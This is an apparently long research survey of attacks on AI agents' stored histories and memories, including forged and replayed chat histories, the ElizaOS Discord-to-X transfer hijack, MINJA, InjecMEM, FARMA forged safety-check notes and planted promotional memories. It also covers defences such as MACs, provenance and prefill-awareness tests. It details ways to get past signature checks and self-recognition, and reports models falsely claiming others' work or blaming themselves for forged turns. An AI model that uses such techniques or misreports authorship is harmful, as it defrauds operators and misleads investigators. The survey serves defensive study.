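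Suppose the same customer returned a kettle last month. The order system listed the return as eligible, and the agent asked her to confirm a $40 refund. Before confirming, she saved a copy of the history in her browser, which was genuine and had a correct code. She then confirmed and received the money. Today she sends the saved copy, followed by "yes". The code is still correct because the shop computed it over exactly those entries. The history doesn't include the payment, so the agent may pay her again. A payment service that allowed only one refund per order would prevent the loss, but the agent would still have acted on an outdated history.

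Stopping this requires two more values under the code:

```
code = MAC(key, session identifier, counter, all entries with their roles)
```

The session identifier is different for every conversation. The counter goes up by one each time the server answers, and the server keeps the latest value for each session. When a request arrives, the server takes these steps:

1. It recomputes the code and rejects the request if the codes differ.
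2. It checks that the session identifier in the history matches the session the customer has open.
3. It checks that the counter in the history equals the stored value for that session.
4. It raises the stored counter, calls the model and sends back the longer history with a new code.

In the kettle conversation, the counter was 2 when the agent asked for confirmation and rose to 3 when it paid. If the customer reopens that session and sends the saved copy, the request fails at step 3 because the copy's counter is 2 and the server's stored counter is 3. If she sends the copy in today's conversation instead, the request fails at step 2.

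Both values are necessary. Without the counter, she could reopen the kettle session and present the earlier copy, since the identifier would still match. The identifier prevents her from waiting until the counter in today's conversation also reaches 2 and presenting the kettle history there. She cannot edit either value, because the code covers both.

The server has to perform steps 3 and 4 as a single operation. Otherwise the customer could send the same copy twice in quick succession, and both requests might pass the check before either raised the counter. The server also needs a way to resend its last answer, because a customer whose connection drops before the answer arrives will be left with an outdated copy. If the server deletes the counters of old sessions to save space, it must treat those sessions as closed, or it could accept a saved history as a new session.

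This scheme requires the server to remember something about every conversation, which the browser-held design was meant to avoid. One number takes far less space than a transcript, so a very large service might still prefer it. A shop that handles refunds will probably want the full transcript for disputes anyway, and then it makes more sense to store the history and load it from there. (Replay can return even with server storage. If the shop lets the browser choose which of OpenAI's stored responses to continue from, an old identifier can lead back to a point before the payment.)

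An authenticated history can still contain text from people the shop has no reason to trust. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins could copy text from the website into the model's context without separating the shop's own words from customer reviews. Of 100 online shops they examined, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from reviews. Seven plugins inserted the copied text as a system message. Such an entry would still pass an authentication check, because the server itself attached the wrong label. In their experiments, the tool role was the safest place for copied text, and other placements raised the success of attacks by up to five times. Authentication has the same limitation for long-term memory, where an attacker may get false entries saved through the agent's normal operation.

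### The providers' own checks on reasoning

Model providers now authenticate one part of the history, the model's encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the "signature" field in each reasoning block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic uses to verify that Claude produced it. The newer check also covers everything before a block, so one changed entry can invalidate every reasoning block after it. The refund shop might expect this check to catch a forged history without any work on its part.

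A forger can often avoid this check by leaving out the reasoning blocks. Anthropic requires them while Claude is in the middle of a series of tool calls, but otherwise lets developers omit the reasoning from earlier turns. An invented conversation with no reasoning blocks contains nothing for Anthropic to check. The newest entries are also unprotected, since no later block covers them yet.

The check does not stop replay of a complete history either. In the kettle conversation, everything before each reasoning block is unchanged since last month, so the blocks should still pass. On four of its newest models, Anthropic accepts a block only from the account that created it or a linked one. This blocks the transfers between accounts that Green demonstrated, but all of the shop's customers reach Claude through the shop's account, so the restriction does not separate one customer's conversation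 from another's.

The check does give the operator a warning sign. When Anthropic drops a reasoning block, it lists the block in its response, and a harness could save that list. An entry would suggest that someone had changed the history, once the operator had ruled out innocent causes such as a switch to a model that cannot read the block.

Other providers offer similar protection. OpenAI advises developers to preserve the history that produced its encrypted reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini attaches signatures to its tool calls and that Google strictly validates them. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google's cloud service has its own *Thought signatures* page, which documents a placeholder that skips validation. Google intends it as a last resort for tool calls that Gemini did not generate, such as those in a conversation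 moved from another company's model. Anyone who can write the raw request could also use the placeholder for a forged call.

These blocks are of limited use to an investigator, who cannot decrypt them without the provider. Anthropic's readable text is a summary written by a different model, and many models omit it by default. If a harness returns a block whose summary was omitted, Anthropic reads the encrypted copy and ignores any text added in the summary's place. An investigator reading an edited transcript could therefore see reasoning that Claude never produced, next to a signature that Anthropic would still accept.

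## ElizaOS and attacks on an agent's stored memory

The authentication codes that protect a website chatbot are much less effective for an agent with long-term memory, because an attacker can get the agent itself to save a false entry. That entry remains in the agent's database exactly as the harness wrote it, and can reappear weeks later in a conversation with someone else.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated attacks on stored memory in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in assets at the time. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, published a revised version of the paper at the Financial Cryptography conference in 2026.

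### A message on Discord and a transfer on X

ElizaOS keeps wallet keys in add-on programs called plugins, where the model can't see them. The model only decides when to call a plugin and with what details, so it can't leak a key, but it can still send money to the wrong address.

ElizaOS stores every conversation, from all users and all connected platforms, in one database that survives restarts. When a new message arrives, the harness adds recent history from this database to the model's context. The framework shares history across users because many of its agents serve online communities whose members want the agent to remember what others have said and decided. But neither ElizaOS nor the model checks who really wrote the retrieved text.

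In the demonstration, the attacker sent the agent one long message on Discord. Most of the message imitated the layout of ElizaOS's stored history. It contained a fake order from an administrator to send all transfers to the attacker's address, followed by fake replies in which the agent agreed and complied. The last line was a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message.

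Later, a user on X asked the same agent to send 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a particular address. The history that ElizaOS retrieved included the planted text, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker instead. The agent's reply named the attacker's address, but the transfer went through about half a minute later. It took place on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no real value, but on the main network it would have been irreversible.

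Nobody had altered the stored entry, and it came from the Discord user it named, so a hash chain or signature over the database would have verified. The false part was inside the message, where that user had written lines that appeared to come from an administrator and the agent. An investigator would have to notice that a single user had typed the entire exchange, which is only possible if the database preserves the boundaries between messages.

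Patlan and colleagues also redirected a test transfer on Cosmos, another blockchain network, by editing the memory database directly. This attack requires write access to the database, and tamper-evident storage could expose the edit.

In the study's one transfer of real money, the agent sent 0.001 ether to someone who had asked for it in a reply on X. No false memory was involved. Instructions telling the model to treat outside posts as data stopped this simple attack. However, if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, no prompt-based defence on X blocked the attacker's request, apparently because the accurate memory of that transfer made an unrelated one look normal.

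### What the benchmark measured

To measure the problem more systematically, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of 685 attacks and 166 cryptocurrency tasks, including transfers, trades and votes in online organizations. They gave the model the same malicious text either in a tool's result or in a block introduced as a summary of past plans and actions. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

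The researchers also tested three versions of the standing instructions. The default version contained no security advice, the secure version warned the model about risky content in memory and tool results, and the confirmation version required the user's approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table shows the results of two of the four models on multi-step trading tasks, the largest task group.

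| Model | Standing instructions | Ordinary tasks completed (of 78) | Attacks that succeeded through a tool result | Attacks that succeeded through memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 68 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Secure | 71 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | Confirmation | 11 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | 74 | Under 1% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Secure | 73 | Under 1% | 57% |
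| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Confirmation | 61 | Under 1% | 36% |

Patlan and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to their own stored history than to outside content. That is plausible, but the test's design may explain part of the gap. In the sample transcript they published, the memory block arrives in the user role and the tool result in the tool role, and models learn to give user messages more weight than tool results. The gap might be smaller in frameworks that insert memories in a lower-ranking role. The tested models are also old by now, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

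The confirmation instructions gave the most protection but also interfered most with ordinary work. GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 ordinary tasks under them, and false memories still worked 44% of the time. The researchers also tried three programs that scan for malicious prompts. The best one missed about half of the false memories, possibly because such programs look for commands and these entries read like a record of things already agreed.

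Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests accompanied by false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests, with examples of sound reasoning for each. They then ran 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite an attack |
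|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 44.6% |
| Security instructions | 55.4% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 85.1% |

The fine-tuned model also did slightly better on ordinary tasks. But the test left out the multi-step tasks that make up most of the benchmark, and the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test. Attackers who knew about the training would presumably write their false memories differently.

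A fixed list of approved addresses would have stopped the transfer on X regardless of what the model had read. Patlan and colleagues consider such lists impractical for people who often pay new addresses, but this is much less of a problem for an agent that pays only a few known parties. They regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation.

### Three other routes into memory

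Whether an attack is realistic depends largely on the access it requires. Researchers have tested at least three other routes, which require very different levels of access.

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a web browser. One agent, Agent-E, writes a plan and then passes each step to a separate component that controls the browser. An attack called plan injection adds steps to the stored plan. The attacker needs write access to the plan's storage, which might be a poorly protected file on the user's device or a third party's cloud storage.

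*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that requires much less access. It works on agents that save past requests and the reasoning behind each answer, then retrieve similar cases as examples. The attacker sends requests as an ordinary user but adds a false claim to them, such as that patient A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning, which it saves with the request. The attacker shortens the claim over a series of requests until it is gone, but the agent keeps substituting patient B for patient A because it copies its earlier examples. The memory then contains normal-looking requests with false reasoning attached. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these cases and may answer with patient B's prescriptions.

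*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message. The first part of the message covers a topic such as health broadly, so that the memory system will retrieve the message for many later questions. The second part is a short string, found by automated search, that pushes the model towards a fixed answer wherever it appears in the context. The search requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so it only works on models whose weights are available.

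| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan injection | Write access to the agent's stored plan or context | 46% on Agent-E and 63% on another agent, Browser-use, with prompt-based defences in place |
| MINJA | Ordinary use of an agent whose users share one memory | 76.8% on average, from 57.0% to 98.9% depending on the agent and data |
| InjecMEM | One message, plus the weights of the model or a close relative | 35.6% on the memory system MemoryOS and 18.1% on MemGPT |

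These rates come from different tasks and count success differently, so they don't show which attack is more effective. The plan injection figures measure how often the agent sent a user's private details to an outside website. In a separate test on Agent-E, plan injection changed the answers to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones. Added steps also worked better when they followed naturally from the user's task. For example, if a user asked for a recipe, the added steps might have the agent search for nearby restaurants, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and then send the address to the attacker.

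MINJA's high average success rate is partly due to the small memories in the experiments. For most of the agents, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones, so the attacker contributed over a fifth of the new entries. On one set of hospital records, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, though it barely changed on two other datasets. Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic attack, but Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over a victim's account.

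Retrieval is the main obstacle for InjecMEM. MemoryOS retrieved the planted message for 46.5% of the relevant questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases. The string was also specific to the model. One found for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still worked on that model after fine-tuning but failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Searching for a string using two model sizes at once raised success on the 14-billion version to 64.2%. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that save messages verbatim, and a system that rewrites everything before saving it might destroy the string.

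### Forged reasoning

Some agents also save notes on their own decisions to avoid repeating work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduces FARMA, an attack that forges these notes. It leaves the facts of a case unchanged but adds entries recording that the agent has already carried out a safety check.

The main example is an agent that is supposed to validate patient records before importing them into a clinical database. The attacker needs write access to the agent's memory and labels each forged entry as the agent's own verified work. In one entry, the attacker claims that an earlier system has checked the identifiers, value ranges and privacy requirements, so checking again is unnecessary. The attacker then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as a growing series of successful imports. These additions make the forgeries more likely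 to come up in a search and defeat defences that look for entries inconsistent with the rest of the memory.

Karamchandani and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials per setting and counted an attack only if the agent had behaved carefully with an empty memory. The health-records agent skipped validation every time, with each of three models. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent. Those two agents could also see search results or product listings when making decisions, whereas the health-records agent had little information besides its memory.

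The same researchers propose a defence called SENTINEL, which screens entries before the agent saves them. Four of its five layers check for suspicious words and untrusted sources. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, scores each entry on five signs of forgery, including stock phrases, claims of perfect success and a claim of more past runs than there are matching entries in memory. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% on the health-records and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries. Without the Reasoning Guard, FARMA's success rate on the health-records agent returned to 100%.

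These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers took the list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates. When they paraphrased those templates in another version of the attack, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection. The check that compares an entry's claimed count with the actual number of entries in memory is harder to evade by rewording. But each sign adds at most 0.2 to the score, and SENTINEL rejects an entry only if its score is above 0.5, so a false count leads to rejection only if at least two other signs are present.

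Signatures would address part of this attack more directly. FARMA's entries pass as the agent's own because the attacker can fill in the source label. If the harness signed each entry, someone who had broken into the database could not add a valid one. However, the harness would still sign notes that a compromised plugin saved through it.

### Memories that companies planted

Ordinary businesses have also tried to plant memories in AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links to AI assistants that it had seen in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant promotional entries in the assistants' memories.

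The links often sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In one case, the instruction was to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to get websites cited more often in AI answers.

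Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The finding therefore shows that companies have a motive and cheap tools, but not how many people received biased advice. Users can often check for themselves because most assistants have a page listing their saved memories.

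These entries would be hard to recognize from a log because the prompt arrives from the user's browser, in the user's session and under the user's name. Unless the assistant also records that the text came from a link, the entry looks like a preference the user expressed.

### Recording where a memory came from

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses provenance, a record of where an entry came from and what it was derived from, to decide which memories may justify an action. The system signs each entry with the writer's key and adds it to a Merkle tree log of the kind used in Certificate Transparency. It also links each entry to its parents, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry.

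Every entry has a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external. Higher numbers mean less trust. A derived entry takes its level from its least trusted parent, ignoring parents whose weight does not exceed a chosen threshold:

```
level(entry) = highest level(parent) among parents with weight > threshold
```

Suppose the refund shop's agent reads an email on Monday that claims to come from a courier. The email says that refunds for lost parcels must go to a certain account. The agent saves a summary and signs it. On Thursday a customer reports a lost parcel, and the agent retrieves the summary and proposes to pay $40 into that account.

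A system that checked only signatures would allow the payment, because the agent did write the summary. MemLineage also records a link from the email to the summary. If the email has level 3 and the link has a weight of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.3, the summary also gets level 3. Before the payment is made, a separate program called the gate finds that the account number depends on the summary and refuses the payment. The agent can still use the summary to tell the customer what the email said. If the shop's own records contain the customer's payment details, the gate can substitute those and let the refund proceed.

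Ouyang and Hou tested a similar case, in which an agent summarized a vendor's document in one session and relied on the summary in the next. With no defence, an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never took the action, although 20 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 16%. GPT-5.2 did not take the action even without a defence. In the main experiment, MemLineage blocked all three types of memory attack, while signatures alone blocked one. That experiment used a scripted agent and fixed weights, so it confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't show whether the system can trace influence correctly in practice.

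Saving an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7, far less than a call to a model. Estimating the weights with a second model adds a model call for every entry saved. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids that call but spreads distrust to entries that an untrusted source barely influenced.

Defenses can also block legitimate actions. In 13 scripted cases where legitimate actions mixed trusted and untrusted information, MemLineage's gate, which checks each detail of an action separately, allowed nine. A simpler rule that refused any sensitive action with untrusted text in view allowed none. Someone also has to decide which sources may authorize which details. In a test on banking tasks, the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own answers. A real operator would have to connect and label invoices, contact lists and other records.

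### Where provenance fails

The method depends on complete parent links. If the agent saves the courier summary without recording the email as its parent, MemLineage finds no untrusted ancestor and treats the summary as trusted. An attacker who can push the estimated weight below the threshold gets the same result. Operators can choose a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but that setting also blocks a payment reminder that the user saved directly.

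Distrust can also fade over a long chain of summaries. Ouyang and Hou consider a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it:

```
link      1      2      3      4      5
weight    0.90   0.63   0.44   0.31   0.22
```

With a threshold of 0.3, the first four summaries inherit the courier email's level, but the fifth does not and is treated as trusted. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make all five inherit it, though more entries would also inherit distrust from a minor source.

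A more basic limitation is that the labels record where an entry came from, not whether it is true. MemLineage trusts the user's own prompts, so a prompt that a company had hidden behind a summary button would probably be trusted too. MINJA poses a similar problem because its attacker is a user. Ouyang and Hou did not test MINJA, but a shared memory would at least need to distinguish one user's entries from another's. That distinction could also have stopped the ElizaOS transfer, since the request on X relied on text from a stranger on Discord.

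Trusted systems make mistakes too. If the shop's order system wrongly returns "eligible", the gate will let the refund through, because the answer has a trusted origin. The links will still help an investigator afterwards, because they lead from the payment back to the order system's answer.

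## A test of whether models notice forged turns of their own

Signatures, authentication codes and provenance labels all work outside the model, so they protect an agent only if its operator has installed them. Without them, the refund chatbot could still protect itself from a forged promise of $40 in the assistant role if its model recognized that it had not written the promise. The model has no memory of earlier calls, but it might notice that the wording or the decision is unlike its own.

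In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell their own text from a prefill, which is text that someone else puts in the assistant role for the model to continue from. They call this ability prefill awareness. Four of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI.

### Indie games or blockbusters

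The researchers used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, because a model may disavow a harmful forged turn without suspecting that it was forged. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which that model chose the same option all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652.

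They then inserted text that argued for one of the two options, in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, breaking off mid-sentence so that the model would carry on from there
- at the start of its answer, as about 25 words that also broke off
- in an earlier turn, as a complete answer, followed by a user message asking for a final choice

The forged promise in the refund chat, like the forgeries sent through website chatbots, is an earlier turn.

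The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detected a forgery if it answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It resisted if its final choice differed from the inserted position, whether or not it suspected a forgery.

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% at the start of its answer and 9% in an earlier turn. It never misidentified its own text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% in its reasoning and 66% at the start of its answer, but it also misidentified up to 4% of its own text as inserted. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions.

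### Detection and resistance come apart

The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one, both or neither. Wang and colleagues report the two middle columns. The outer two are calculated from the detection rates and may be off by about a percentage point.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected and resisted | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
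| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

The two measures, detection and resistance, disagreed in 32 to 40% of trials, apparently because they depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold and resistance barely changed. Text that argued against the model's own preference, rather than for it, raised the odds of resistance about 32-fold but did not quite double the odds of detection.

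The model resisted forged turns mostly by returning to a settled preference, and it resisted much less on questions it had answered less consistently. This is discouraging for agents, because a model has no settled preference about most of what matters in a record, such as whether the shop promised a refund or which account should receive it.

Resistance without detection can also mislead an investigator. In about 40% of the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted, it gave its own answer without mentioning the inserted one. Wang and colleagues ran a further test with moral questions and statements about an AI's own conduct. Resistance to insertions in the reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while detection fell to about chance. Opus 4.5 blamed the question or took the forged text for its own mistake. After one forged turn, it wrote that "my first response was overthinking it". An investigator reading that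 record would find a genuine message in which the agent accepts responsibility for a forged one.

Work on the internals of models suggests why a model's reaction to a forged turn can differ from what it reports. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models continue their own text with more certainty than text by other models. But when the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B whether its reply had been prefilled, the model relied on a different process, which compared the reply with the topic it had intended to write about. Changing the stored intention changed the model's answer, even though the reply stayed the same. The researchers did not test agents, whose histories mix the model's words with tool results and documents.

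### What gives a forgery away

Opus 4.5 did much better when the researchers let it reason before answering or explained how insertions work. Under the strongest prompting it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. For earlier turns, its balanced accuracy rose from near 50% to about 70%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on forged and genuine text, so guessing scores 50%.)

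The 95% figure is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it seems. The researchers could not insert text into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply, between tags that mark reasoning. Opus 4.5 cited the unusual structure 97% of the time when explaining why it had flagged these insertions. For earlier turns, it usually cited the style or a contradiction with its later answer.

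Warning the model in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also led to false alarms. In unaltered conversations, Opus 4.5 retracted its own earlier answer 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning. A refund agent that did the same would sometimes break promises it had actually made.

Imitation is a more serious problem. For the main results, the tested model wrote the inserted texts itself, on instruction. When the researchers also gave it five of its ordinary answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. A customer who wants to forge a message from the refund agent already has samples of its writing in its replies to her.

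At the other extreme, the researchers had the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of these, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076.

### Longer transcripts

Agent histories are much longer than these short exchanges. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts of coding tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and asked six models whether they had written the assistant's turns. The results depended heavily on the type of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. A different wording reduced Opus 4.5's score on coding tasks to 52%.

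Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and that had passed its test, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." GPT-5.2 had a similar bias, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Investigations usually begin with a failure, so a model that tends to claim successes and disown failures would be an unreliable source of evidence.

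Stray formatting also affected the answers. The software that reloaded the transcripts had attached tags, invisible in the transcript viewer, to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing the tags shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. An operator's harness could easily leave similar traces in a genuine history, for instance when moving a conversation from one provider to another.

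To compare models more fairly, the researchers gave 14 of them the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replacements. Given one original and one replaced turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did.

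### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied harmful requests instead. They gave ten open-weight models 1,085 prompts from safety benchmarks and forced each reply to begin with words chosen to make the model comply. Then they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant it 25.3% of the time on average.

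When asked whether it had intended its replies, Qwen3-14B separated forced replies from natural ones better than any other model, and claimed only 12.7% of the forced ones as intended. But when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it almost always answered no, whether or not its opening had been forced. An investigator could therefore find the model denying both that it intended a reply and that anyone tampered with it.

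Much of the apparent recognition seems to be a reaction to harmful content. When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety rules or said they had not intended it. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal most closely tied to refusals in six of the models, the difference between forced and natural replies nearly disappeared. With harmless forced openings, the Qwen models showed almost no difference even without this change, although the Gemma models did. A forged promise of $40 contains no harmful content, so a model that reacts only to such content would not disown it.

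Training made every model with at least 8 billion parameters better at answering the question about intent, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more likely to comply after a forced opening, one of them by 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening a model's outputs with an independent guardrail.

### Evidence from newer models

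Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested were already well behind the best models. Models have clearly become better at recognizing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which provide more evidence of style than a one-line promise in a chat. Naming the company would also not expose a forger who used a model from the same company.

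More direct tests are less encouraging, though they mostly involve weaker models:

- *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models whether the previous message came from them, the user or the system. Seven recognized their own messages.
- *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked five models whether they had written a piece of code. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 cases, while Grok and Gemini said yes to most of the code they saw.
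- Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that four open models detected edits to their reasoning only slightly better than chance, even after a warning. They did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing the word "the" with an unrelated word while they were writing their answers. All 19 became less certain of their next words, but they reported the substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Some models remarked on the odd word and then invented an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke, and one apologized for a mistake it had not made.

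Newer models do not always resist prefills better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other measures of alignment. None of this work repeats the preference test on the current leading models, so their detection rates could be well above those of Opus 4.5.

### Using recognition as a warning sign

Even perfect self-recognition would detect only some kinds of tampering. It wouldn't expose a forged tool result, such as a false "eligible" from the order system, because the model doesn't write tool results. It also wouldn't expose an omitted entry, which leaves no text to examine, or a replayed history, in which the model really did write the assistant messages.

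A check outside the model does not depend on style. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, report that checking the stored history caught all 126 alterations in the tests of each model, with no false alarms. A perfect score is unsurprising for a comparison of digests. However, attacks that spread a false claim over several harmless-looking pieces got past every defence in the study.

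False alarms also matter more in practice than in a balanced experiment. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations and someone has forged a message in ten of them. If the model disowned 4% of genuine histories, as Sonnet 4.5 did for earlier turns, the shop would get about 400 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten forgeries, only about one alarm in 41 would be real.

Before a large payment, a harness could still ask the model in a separate call whether it wrote the turns attributed to it. A "no" would be a reason to hold the payment and compare the history with a trusted copy, but a "yes" should not relax any other check. However, an operator with a trusted copy can compare every history with it, and each comparison costs less than a model call. Recognition is therefore most useful when no trusted copy exists, as with an old transcript that nobody protected at the time.

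## Hearsay, a benchmark of who can check an agent's record

When nobody has kept a trusted copy of a run, an investigator has only the record the harness wrote. Dai and colleagues built the Hearsay benchmark to measure how much readers can learn from such a record and how much of it they can prove. The name comes from the legal rule against hearsay, under which a party cannot prove a claim just by citing its own out-of-court statement. The study appeared in September 2026, and the researchers ran stricter tests in November.

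### Sixteen frameworks without an outside witness

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They left out Claude Code because they could not pin its source code to a public version. They found no log in any of the sixteen that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written.

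Hearsay also ranks the frameworks by record integrity. Fourteen are at the bottom of the scale because they either keep no lasting record or rewrite or delete it in normal operation. One of these is Cline, a coding agent that keeps an append-only audit log but rewrites or deletes its session record. The other two frameworks, aider and DeepSeek's harness, only add to their records. DeepSeek's harness also computes a checksum over its record, but an outsider gains little from a checksum that the harness itself computes.

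Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring and had to quote a real line of code for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the exercise and also found no log that an outsider could check. Two people checked 33 of the scores, but none of those concerned this property, so the finding depends on models reading code. Because models can overlook things in a large codebase, the researchers had another model list files that the first reading might have missed. A new search of those files did not change the result.

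### Fourteen tasks and three questions

In the benchmark, five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) each attempted fourteen tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs, all using Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs in open-source software.

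Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records. Each model had to reconstruct the steps of the run, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. Groups of human readers did some of these tasks.

Readers received the record and two files that the benchmark itself had produced. One contained the output of the failing test before the run, and the other listed the final code changes.

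Readers had to support their answers with quotations. A program located each quotation and labelled it according to who had written the passage:

- The agent's own words count as narration.
- Tool output that the harness recorded counts as corroborated, because it is not just the agent's claim.
- Text from outside the harness counts as corroborated and also as independently witnessed.

In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". A reader who quoted the tool had corroborated evidence, while one who quoted the agent had only the agent's word. The labels do not depend on how readers judged their own evidence, so the researchers could compare the labels with those judgments.

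### Naming the fault and proving it

All three models were good at naming the fault. They were much worse at judging their evidence, as the table shows.

| Reader | Runs in which it named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations that were corroborated | Quotations from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 16% |
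| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 16% |

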